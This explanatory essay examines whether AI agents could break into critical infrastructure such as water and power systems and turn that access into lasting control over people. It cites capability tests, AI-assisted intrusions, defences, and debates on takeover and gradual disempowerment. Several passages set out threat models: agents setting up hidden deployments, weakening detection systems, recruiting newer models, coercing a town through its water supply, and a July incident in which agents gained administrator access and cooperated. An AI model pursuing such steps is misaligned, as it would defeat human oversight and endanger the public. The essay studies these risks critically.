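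In 2016, a unit of Russian military intelligence attacked the grid in Kyiv with a program called CRASHOVERRIDE. CSET treats it as the successor to Stuxnet because the code itself manipulated the power system's industrial processes, whereas people had worked the controls in the 2015 attack. Experts had to learn about the target in advance so they could build much of the necessary knowledge into the software. An AI agent could reduce the need for that preparation if it were able to work out an unfamiliar site after it arrived.

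### What AI agents have done in tests

In the summer of 2025, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, tested how quickly Claude Sonnet 4 could re-create specific attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. Defenders could then practice against those attacks and check whether their changes had helped. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* gives the laboratory's estimate that the work took three hours instead of several weeks. The researchers chose the attacks and gave Claude ready-made tools, so the test measured speed under expert direction. Claude showed some independence when one of the tools failed and it found another known method that did the same job.

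Britain's AISI has measured what agents can do with less help, using two simulated networks. "The Last Ones" represents a company's office network, and a complete attack on it takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours of work for a human expert. "Cooling Tower" focuses on operational technology. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, the model completed the attack on the office network in 3 of 10 attempts and never completed Cooling Tower. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* says this doesn't necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections before it had to attack the industrial equipment.

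AISI then tested a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it completed the office network in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. With only ten attempts, the Cooling Tower result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, but one success is enough to show that a model can complete it. Anthropic has released several newer models since.

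The conditions favored the agents. Both networks are small and undefended, and the agent starts with access to them. It also isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. AISI therefore declined to say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The test measures whether an agent can get from initial access to a specified goal inside an OT environment, but not whether it could keep what it gained if people tried to remove it.

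Two security companies published more dramatic results in October 2026. Frenos tested ten AI models on planning attacks against industrial systems, such as the software that monitors water treatment. The models received information about a possible target and had to work out the steps to a given objective. In 2,520 attempts at complete plans, three of the models succeeded roughly 90% of the time, Sabin reports. Three others that Frenos considered frontier models managed only 17.9% to 31.9%. Among models that anyone can download, the best foreign one succeeded 36.2% of the time and the best American one 5.2%.

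A plan can be correct on paper and still fail at the site, because a valve sticks or a diagram is out of date. Suppose a plan has 15 steps and each has a 95% chance of working in practice. The chance that all of them work the first time is

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46,

so even a very good plan would fail more often than not. An agent can do better than this if it can retry a failed step without consequences, and worse if one failure brings an engineer to the control room. Frenos' co-founder Harry Thomas also pointed out that the test used a fairly simple setup, and that better software around the models could have improved their plans.

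Frenos sells security to the kinds of companies that these results would worry, and it did not name the models, so outsiders can't repeat the test. The wide spread between models is some evidence that the tasks were not trivial. It also means that in October some leading models could plan an attack on a water system, while others mostly could not.

In tests that went beyond planning, AI models met every objective in eight scenarios in an isolated laboratory at the consulting firm Booz Allen, according to Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*. The agents navigated unfamiliar industrial systems, adapted when blocked, and moved physical equipment. One agent went from a breach at the edge of the network to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. Booz Allen also sells operational technology (OT) security. Its *OT Cybersecurity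 for Business* describes its laboratories as copies of real equipment and software, which makes the result more relevant than one from a purely simulated plant.

This is the best evidence so far that agents can get some operational control over physical machines. It also weakens the argument that differences between sites will keep agents out, since the systems were unfamiliar to them. How much control it demonstrates depends on what an agent would need to do. Moving a piece of equipment once might be enough to cause an outage or open a gate. But the factory's agent would need the substation to keep giving the factory priority for weeks, through storms and repairs, without making the operators suspicious. Getting around an obstacle also doesn't show that an agent could keep control of a plant while crews switch its pumps to manual operation.

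### What people have done with AI agents

In real attacks, people have so far used AI agents mainly to gain access. The most informative case is an intrusion at a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area in Mexico. An unknown attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to help break into several Mexican government organizations between December 2025 and February 2026. The security company Gambit recovered a large collection of the attacker's materials, and Dragos, an OT security company, analyzed more than 350 of the items that concerned the utility.

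The attacker had entered the utility's office network in January and asked Claude to survey it. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, nobody had told Claude anything about industrial systems, and the attacker had shown no earlier interest in them. Claude nonetheless noticed a server, recognized that it connected industrial equipment with the office network, judged it to be an important target, read the manufacturer's documentation and tried to log in. The attempts failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker ever reached the utility's operational technology.

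Claude picked out the industrial system although its instructions didn't mention one. But the attacker had asked for a survey, and an intruder's survey is meant to identify valuable targets. The episode shows that a model can supply knowledge its user lacks, which reduces the expertise an attacker needs. It is not evidence that Claude wanted control of a water system for some purpose of its own. The server that Claude failed to enter had only a password page, which shows that an ordinary defense can succeed.

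The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, citing Gambit's findings, reports that AI tools did the vast majority of the technical work across the campaign, but that the attacker had broken into several of the victims by hand. Dragos concluded that the models added speed but no new methods. They identified the utility's industrial server within hours, which usually takes people considerably longer, so defenders have less time between a breach of the office network and an attempt to reach the industrial equipment.

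In November 2026, Switzerland's cybersecurity agency confirmed the country's first five attacks with AI agents, four of which succeeded. Three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). The agency did not name the victims and does not know who was responsible. It described agents that look for security weaknesses, carry out attacks on their own and switch methods when defenses respond.

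In these cases "succeeded" means the agents broke into computer systems. Nobody has reported a major disruption, so on present evidence the attacks reached the first rung. The agency's Italian counterpart described agents breaking into a large number of systems within a few hours, and Britain's NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Some of the British incidents disrupted internet services by taking websites offline, but they did not disrupt physical equipment such as pumps.

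Other attackers have targeted industrial controllers directly. In August 2026, US agencies warned that attackers were using AI to write scripts to attack Siemens controllers, which are common in water, energy and manufacturing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026). But attackers don't always need AI for this. Help Net Security describes a group, probably linked to Iran, that has attacked controllers in American water systems, energy companies and government facilities since at least March 2026. The group didn't need to exploit a security flaw because it used the manufacturer's own configuration software, an industrial version of living off the land.

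Dragos sees no sign that attackers have used autonomous agents to disrupt infrastructure, and it thinks fear and hype have distorted public discussion of the possibility. This judgment deserves some weight because Dragos sells OT security and has little commercial reason to play down the threat. But its annual report also found that in 2025 human intruders were mapping how plants control their physical processes, whereas earlier intruders had tended to break in and wait (summarized in Sivesind, 2026, *OT/ICS Report*). An intruder needs that knowledge to get from access to operational control, and an AI agent could help collect it.

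The public record is also more complete for some rungs than for others. Because a blackout is hard to hide, the lack of any known blackout caused by an AI agent is fairly good evidence that there hasn't been a large one. The small number of known cases of quiet access is only weak evidence that such access is rare, because it is easy to hide.

### Defenses and the pressure against them

The safest physical defenses are those that no message can change. A mechanical interlock that stops two valves from being open at once works the same way after an intrusion as before it. But engineers designed it for accidents, based on which combinations of faults were likely, and an intruder can deliberately produce an unlikely one. A company also gives up part of the protection if it replaces the interlock with a networked device so that staff can adjust it from the office.

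Separated networks apply the same idea to data. A company can use a link that physically carries signals in only one direction, so that readings leave the plant and no commands come back. This suits a language model that only analyzes readings, but not an engineer who wants to restart a pump from home or a supplier contracted to adjust its machines remotely. SANS now considers such suppliers a main route for attacks on OT, because one supplier often has trusted access to many plants. An attacker who breaks into the firm that services a plant's turbines can get into the plant even if its own defenses are strong.

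Many companies lack even basic separation between their industrial devices and the internet. Geller (2026) reports in *Internet exposure of AI tools, ICS devices continues to grow* that the number of industrial devices anyone can reach over the internet is still growing. Years of warnings and several hacking campaigns have made little difference. An agent can reach these devices without going through the office network, so estimates of how long it would take to get from that network to the machines don't apply.

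Manual operation is the most important defense against lasting control, because it doesn't depend on finding the intruder. The crews in Ukraine could close a breaker without knowing how the intruder had opened it. But CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and may overlook dangers that the AI misses. They recommend that staff keep practicing and check an AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate thermometer, a voltage reading or their own senses. For example, an operator who can hear a pump running has reason to doubt a screen that shows it switched off.

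The agencies also write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because a model can invent a plausible but false reading or answer. They don't oppose all AI in plants. Their guidance includes a worked example of a fictional company that wants 30 days' warning before a generator fails, where a wrong prediction might mean replacing a part too early. They also advise companies to check whether an established technology would do the job before buying a more complicated one.

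This advice limits what a company's own AI can do, much as least privilege does for a software agent. It would stop the billing agent from inheriting control of the pumps by accident. It doesn't affect an agent that breaks in from outside, and it isn't binding. A company can follow every recommendation when it installs a system, then expand its role over the next few years because each small extension has worked so far.

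Money pushes companies in that direction. Someone has to watch a control room for 168 hours a week, so at 40 hours per person one desk takes

168 / 40 = 4.2

full-time employees, before holidays and illness. A small utility that lets an AI system watch at night can save a large part of that cost. Keeping crews who can run every station by hand costs more again, and in most years the company will hardly need them. The agencies themselves list savings and efficiency among the reasons to adopt AI.

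Better security competes for the same money. Sabin notes that many operators are short of staff and funds, and that testing or upgrading their equipment can interrupt a service people depend on. A water company can't wait until Sunday to restart its computers, as an office can, because the town needs water every day. The White House, AI companies and security organizations have recently started programs to reduce these costs. Such programs can pay for a firewall or an inspection fairly quickly, but a utility that has let its experienced operators go will need years to train new ones.

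## From operating a system to lasting power over people

An agent that runs a town's water system has power over the town only until a crew switches the pumps to manual. To keep that power when people want it back, the agent would need computers to run on, someone to repair both the computers and the pumps, and a way to withstand attempts to remove it. It would also need a way to turn control of the water into obedience, because choosing which district gets water doesn't by itself determine what the people there do.

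### Computers to run on

The owner of the chips a model runs on can switch them off. If the agent runs in a rented cloud account, the provider can close the account and end the agent's control of the pumps without sending anyone to the pumping station. A second copy on somebody else's machines would survive this, but it would have to break into the controls again after the company had changed its passwords. The company can therefore regain control of its pumps without finding every copy of the agent, though it would have to keep guarding against another break-in.

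The agent's supply of computing power also has to keep up with everyone else's. An agent that depends on stolen computing time competes with companies that can buy newer chips and run newer models, including models that search for it. The agent would be much more secure if people paid for its machines because they wanted the work it did.

### People or robots to do the repairs

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee about when AI could manage without human labor. Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for systems with enough mines, factories, power plants and robots to maintain themselves and keep growing if every human died. She thinks such systems will more likely than not exist within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years. His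 median estimate is fifty years, and he allows a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about robots. Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and Cotra suspects that poor software limits them more than poor bodies do. Lee thinks the bodies are also far behind. Human hands sense touch and control force very precisely, and a human body can work for decades, while a robot may need a new elbow motor after a week. He also remembers seeing sidewalk delivery robots that worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere, but six years later they still hadn't.

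A rough calculation shows how much depends on growth. Suppose manufacturers make 10,000 robots this year and double production every year, and every robot keeps working and does one person's job. After eleven years the total is

10,000 × (2¹¹ − 1) ≈ 20 million.

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, so her ten-year forecast requires somewhat faster growth or less need for labor. If each robot lasted only a week, there wouldn't be 20 million working at once until year 18. Production would probably stop doubling long before then, because few businesses would buy robots that wear out so quickly.

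Lee also doubts that AI systems would have the necessary knowledge. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and textbooks, other people might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies have a financial reason to train AI on what those workers know, and that very capable systems could learn the rest by trial and error.

An AI system would need self-sufficiency to outlive humanity, but it could hold power over people without it, as human rulers have usually relied on others to maintain their infrastructure. Lee can imagine an AI system making a society's high-level decisions while people with cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions, though he hopes they wouldn't put up with it. He thinks this would take tens of millions of people, who could then stop the machines by staying home. Cotra worries that if a few thousand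 people were enough, a small group of willing helpers or coerced workers could make a takeover possible.

### From a service to obedience

Suppose the agent threatens to cut off the town's water unless the council does what it asks. Removing the agent would cost $10 million for new controllers, extra crews and trucks of drinking water, while its demands cost the town $1 million a year. Giving in is cheaper at first, but after ten years the town would have spent the same $10 million and would still have the agent. A council that plans more than ten years ahead should pay for removal now if it expects removal to work. To stay, the agent must keep its demands small, which limits its power, or make removal more expensive.

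The council must also believe the threat. Once the agent has cut off the water, it has little left to bargain with, so the council risks little by sending in the crews. The threat is stronger if the agent controls a whole region's electricity, because the crews need working fuel pumps and telephones, although the agent's own computers may need that electricity too.

An agent could sometimes get people to act without threatening them. Repair crews already take their next job from a list on a screen, so an agent that wrote the list could direct them. This works only for instructions that resemble ordinary work, such as replacing a pump. A crew probably wouldn't follow an instruction to arrest the mayor.

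Owners may also keep a system they dislike because they can no longer do without it. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics of their paper *AI Survival Stories*, call this a "point of no return" dynamic. The more widely an economy uses AI, the harder the AI becomes to remove, so an agent in this position may not need threats or secrecy to stay in place.

### Cotra's path from one company to governments

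In August 2026, after the investigation at OpenAI, Cotra described how agents might take control by starting inside an AI company. They would first set up a hidden deployment, meaning copies of themselves running on the company's computers without its knowledge. They would then weaken the systems meant to detect them and draw newer, more capable models into the group. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the group could come to control its operations and how it develops future models. By then, governments and armed forces might depend fully on those models, and the group could seize "hard power", meaning military force.

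Cotra's readers asked what the mechanism would be. One listed possibilities including nanotechnology, superhuman persuasion, a robot coup and nuclear threats, and noted that most wouldn't be available within six months. Cotra expanded her explanation on August 30. Her six-month forecast covers only the first step, a hidden deployment, which she thinks leading agents will probably be able to set up by about the end of February 2027. She calls the later steps plausible but gives no dates for them. The forecast is about ability, so it could come true even if no agent tries to set up a hidden deployment.

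The first step has the most evidence, because agents did gain administrator access at OpenAI itself. But the agents in July were mostly trying to pass a test, and a deployment that lasts for months has no obvious use for that goal. One reader asked why OpenAI hadn't run the test on machines with no outside connections. That would have protected Hugging Face, but it would help less against Cotra's path, which starts on the company's own network, where agents need access to do useful work.

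A hidden deployment would also have to be small enough to escape notice and large enough to matter. Say that a company has a million chips, each costing $3 an hour to run, and the deployment uses 1,000 of them. The yearly cost is

1,000 × $3 × 8,760 hours ≈ $26 million.

A company that spends tens of billions of dollars might overlook the group if it used only a thousandth of the company's computing power. With a tenth, the group would be a serious rival to the company's own research, but that share would cost about $2.6 billion a year, and somebody would probably question the expense.

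The next step requires newer models to join the group. They would be trained differently and might report the group to the company. No agent alerted a person in July, which gives little reason to count on such a report, but those agents all faced the same test and could benefit from each other's help. Cotra suggests that the group could try to align newer models with its own interests. That would also be difficult, because AI companies can't yet reliably give their models the goals they want, even with full access and large research staffs. The group would have to do better than the companies while working in secret.

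Companies are already handing AI systems much of the work that the third step depends on. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September 2026 and is speeding up the development of the next model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). People still decide what to build and can cancel a project, but they increasingly rely on AI systems for reports on its progress.

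Discovery can also reverse this step. The Center for AI Safety reports that after the July attack, OpenAI slowed its research and paused internal uses of its Astra model that did not meet stricter security standards. Cotra fears that later groups will be harder to detect and that companies may cover up problems, so the next warning may be less clear.

The last step is the least developed. An army that depends on an AI system for its supplies could be helpless without it, but the soldiers wouldn't necessarily fight for the system. The group would also face governments that buy from other companies. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* makes a similar objection to an earlier story by Holden Karnofsky, in which hundreds of millions of AI systems employed in research turn on their employers. The story seems to leave out geopolitics and the messiness of events. Cotra could answer that full dependence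 would remove most of these obstacles, but then people would have given the models much of their control by relying on them so heavily.

### Control that people give away

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control through a long series of useful improvements in AI, without a takeover. People influence the economy, culture and the state partly by explicit means, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need them. A company has to offer wages that workers will accept, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

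If AI systems did this work, people could still vote and shop but lose much of their influence. For example, a ruler who orders troops to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse, and an automated force might remove that worry. A government that raised most of its taxes from AI companies would have less reason to care whether its citizens prospered.

Losses in one area can cause losses in another, because economic power affects politics and culture, and both affect the economy. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may get richer while their share of wealth and influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet their basic needs. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps a version of absolute disempowerment in which AI displaces people from their jobs until they can't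 afford to live.

A water company could lose control this way without anyone deciding to give it up. Suppose it has 40 operators who can run the water system by hand, and each year a tenth of those remaining leave and aren't replaced. Manual operation takes at least 15 people. After nine years the company has about 15.5 such operators (40 × 0.9⁹), and after ten years about 14. No single year's saving looks reckless, but from the tenth year the company can't switch off its AI system without risking the water supply.

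This example doesn't require an AI system to seek power. Kulveit and colleagues say their route needs no coordinated power-seeking, and *Dimensional Characterization* classes gradual loss of control as unintentional, with no single agent causing it. In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a similar danger, saying that society could come to rely on systems it doesn't understand and drift in a strange direction "without a drop of malevolence from anyone" (Washington Times, 2025). Objections to instrumental convergence, such as Thorstad's and Gallow's, therefore don't apply to this route. Competition between companies and between countries would be enough to drive it.

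It is less clear that AI systems would end up with power over people. Even if the water company's board can no longer run the water by hand, the system isn't overruling anyone as long as it still does whatever the board tells it. In some versions, a few owners would gain the influence that everyone else lost. The gradual route could therefore make control very hard to take back, but this doesn't mean that an AI system would use that control against people's will. It would be much easier for a system to do so later, however, because it would already have access to the infrastructure and the public would already depend on it.

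*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. That assumption needs a defense, because AI companies depend on paying customers, chip factories and reliable electricity, which a society in serious disorder might not provide for long.

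### The dispute of November 2026

AI leaders have begun to argue in public about how much control people should give away. In October 2026, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard that the industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would replace humans as the driving force of society. He said people shared it because they thought the outcome was inevitable, not because they thought it was good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). The next month, he published the lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus*.

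*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who fits this description. He did not want a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently, but he saw no alternative once superintelligence arrived, and he thought such rule much better than everyone dying.

On November 25, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She cited several remarks by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, including one from February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, had rejected any "handover" of society,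 and Altman wanted people to keep "agency over the future".

Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he favored surrendering free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The Straits Times noted that he did not address his earlier remarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the denial consistent with everything else he knew Amodei had said in public, while Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, considers support for a handover a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing.

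The case for delegating decisions, as Mills describes it, often starts from self-driving cars. If they are safer than human drivers, more people will die if we refuse to use them. This is a good argument for cars, because people can count crashes and a city can still ban the cars if something goes wrong. It is much weaker for government, where people disagree about what counts as success and may not be able to reverse the decision to delegate.

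Amodei's distinction is sound for a single task, but it gets harder to apply as AI systems take on more tasks. If they draft the budget, forecast its effects and check the results, elected officials may still sign it but be unable to judge it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears a future in which nobody understands finance, politics or science. Amodei wants humans to supervise AI systems when they build their successors, because AI abilities could otherwise advance too fast for people to control.

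On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They warned that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). This worry about understanding would remain even if no AI system ever sought power.

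Mowshowitz doubts that any company has a workable plan for keeping control, other than not building superintelligence. He discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to use AI for monitoring and to keep well-aligned systems ahead of badly aligned ones. The proposal would need a cap on the pace of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set one. Mowshowitz also quotes an OpenAI employee, writing as roon, who finds it easy to oppose a handover in principle but observes that organizations have long succeeded by betting on AI. If roon is right, executives' stated intentions are a poor guide to how much their companies will delegate.

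### Rivals and institutions

Skeptics reply that other people and other AI systems would resist. In a commentary on *AI Survival Stories*, Dung suggests that aligned systems might restrain misaligned ones. Cappelen and colleagues respond with a simple model that assumes, for illustration, a 60% chance that a superintelligent system is aligned. If there is only one such system, humanity has a 60% chance of survival. If there are many, about 60% of them are aligned, and if all the systems bargain peacefully, the aligned ones get about 60% of the resources and humanity survives. A risk-averse person would prefer this guaranteed share to a 60% chance of getting everything.

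But they give three reasons why the model may be too hopeful. The systems might fight instead of bargaining. Misaligned systems might find it easy to destroy humanity even with aligned ones around. Aligned systems might also be less capable, because making a system safe can reduce what it can do. The July agents raise a further, practical doubt. Having many systems provides a check only if some of them are willing to oppose the others, and these agents cooperated readily even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

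Human opposition is already visible. Castro cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed building a data center in their community, which is directly relevant to the supply of computing power. Two other commentators on *AI Survival Stories*, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, suggest that rapid job losses could make people angry enough to win a ban on more capable AI.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that a worldwide ban would last. They know of no good example of labor unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation, and the Luddites failed to stop textile machines in England. Their closest exception is New Jersey, which still forbids drivers to pump their own gasoline. A ban in one country would also give the others an economic advantage. But people could block a particular takeover with much less than a lasting worldwide ban. A government that keeps a second supplier and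 a trained crew at each power station makes the last step of Cotra's path harder.

### How strong the desire for power would have to be

*AI Survival Stories* starts from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Destruction here includes extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. One way humanity could survive is alignment, in which powerful systems don't destroy humanity because doing so wouldn't serve their goals. Cappelen and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because of instrumental convergence.

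Much like Thorstad, Svarc replies in *Defending Alignment* that instrumental convergence doesn't settle how much power a system would seek. Nation-states want power and have conflicting goals, but that alone is no reason to expect them to destroy humanity. Svarc argues that expecting this of AI requires a much stronger claim, which he calls Instrumental Power Risk: for a wide range of plausible goals, an AI system's best chance of achieving everything it wants is to pursue power even if that destroys humanity.

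Cappelen and colleagues are sympathetic to the general point and accept that the force of instrumental convergence is unsettled. But they dispute the comparison with states, which keep the peace partly through deterrence. Deterrence works only if each side can hurt the other, and people may be unable to deter a vastly more powerful AI system. Cappelen and colleagues are also considering a period of thousands of years, over which states might well cause a catastrophe of their own.

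They add that AI systems might live under hostile conditions, in which people constantly replace them, take the products of their labor and frustrate their goals. A desire for self-preservation would then be more dangerous. They divide this risk into three questions: whether a system seeks power, whether people treat it very badly, and whether catastrophe follows if both are true. With illustrative answers of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the result is

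0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03,

or three percentage points. They need only a few points, because instrumental convergence is one of several reasons they give for doubting alignment.

That is a reasonable defense of their estimate, but it doesn't answer Svarc's main criticism, and deterrence remains possible as long as AI systems need millions of people to keep their machines working. Like Thorstad's objection, however, Svarc's applies only to the destruction of humanity, and a system could pursue lasting control of its own electricity supply without trying to destroy humanity.

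### Extinction and disempowerment

A 2025 analysis by RAND, an American research organization, found that it would be possible but extremely difficult for AI to cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that pandemics are a bigger threat than the other two. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), AI could still do great damage if somebody programmed it to, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make decisions. People control all three conditions for now, but on the gradual route they would hand over access and decision-making.

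RAND's result on extinction is not a direct argument against lasting control, because the two have different requirements. An AI system could rule without reaching people on remote islands, as it would have to do to cause extinction. But it would have to keep the water supply running and people working, which isn't necessary for extinction.

The word "disempowerment" also covers different losses. In another commentary on *AI Survival Stories*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh draws on Bales and colleagues to describe a future in which competition between AI and human populations leaves people with unacceptably low average wellbeing. Cappelen and colleagues find that outcome hard to explain. They ask why AI systems that controlled people and competed with them for resources would stop at leaving them poor, when the systems would gain more by taking the rest.

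One possible answer is that the systems might still need some human labor or care about people a little. But this answer and the argument it responds to are both about welfare, and people can lose power without becoming worse off in that sense. Elon Musk, quoted by Mills, expects humans to become "like pet Labradors", which are usually well fed but have little control over their lives. A comfortable population with no say in its future might be doing fine by Bales and colleagues' measure, but *AI Survival Stories* would count it as a case of AI destroying humanity, because people had lost the ability to control their own destiny.
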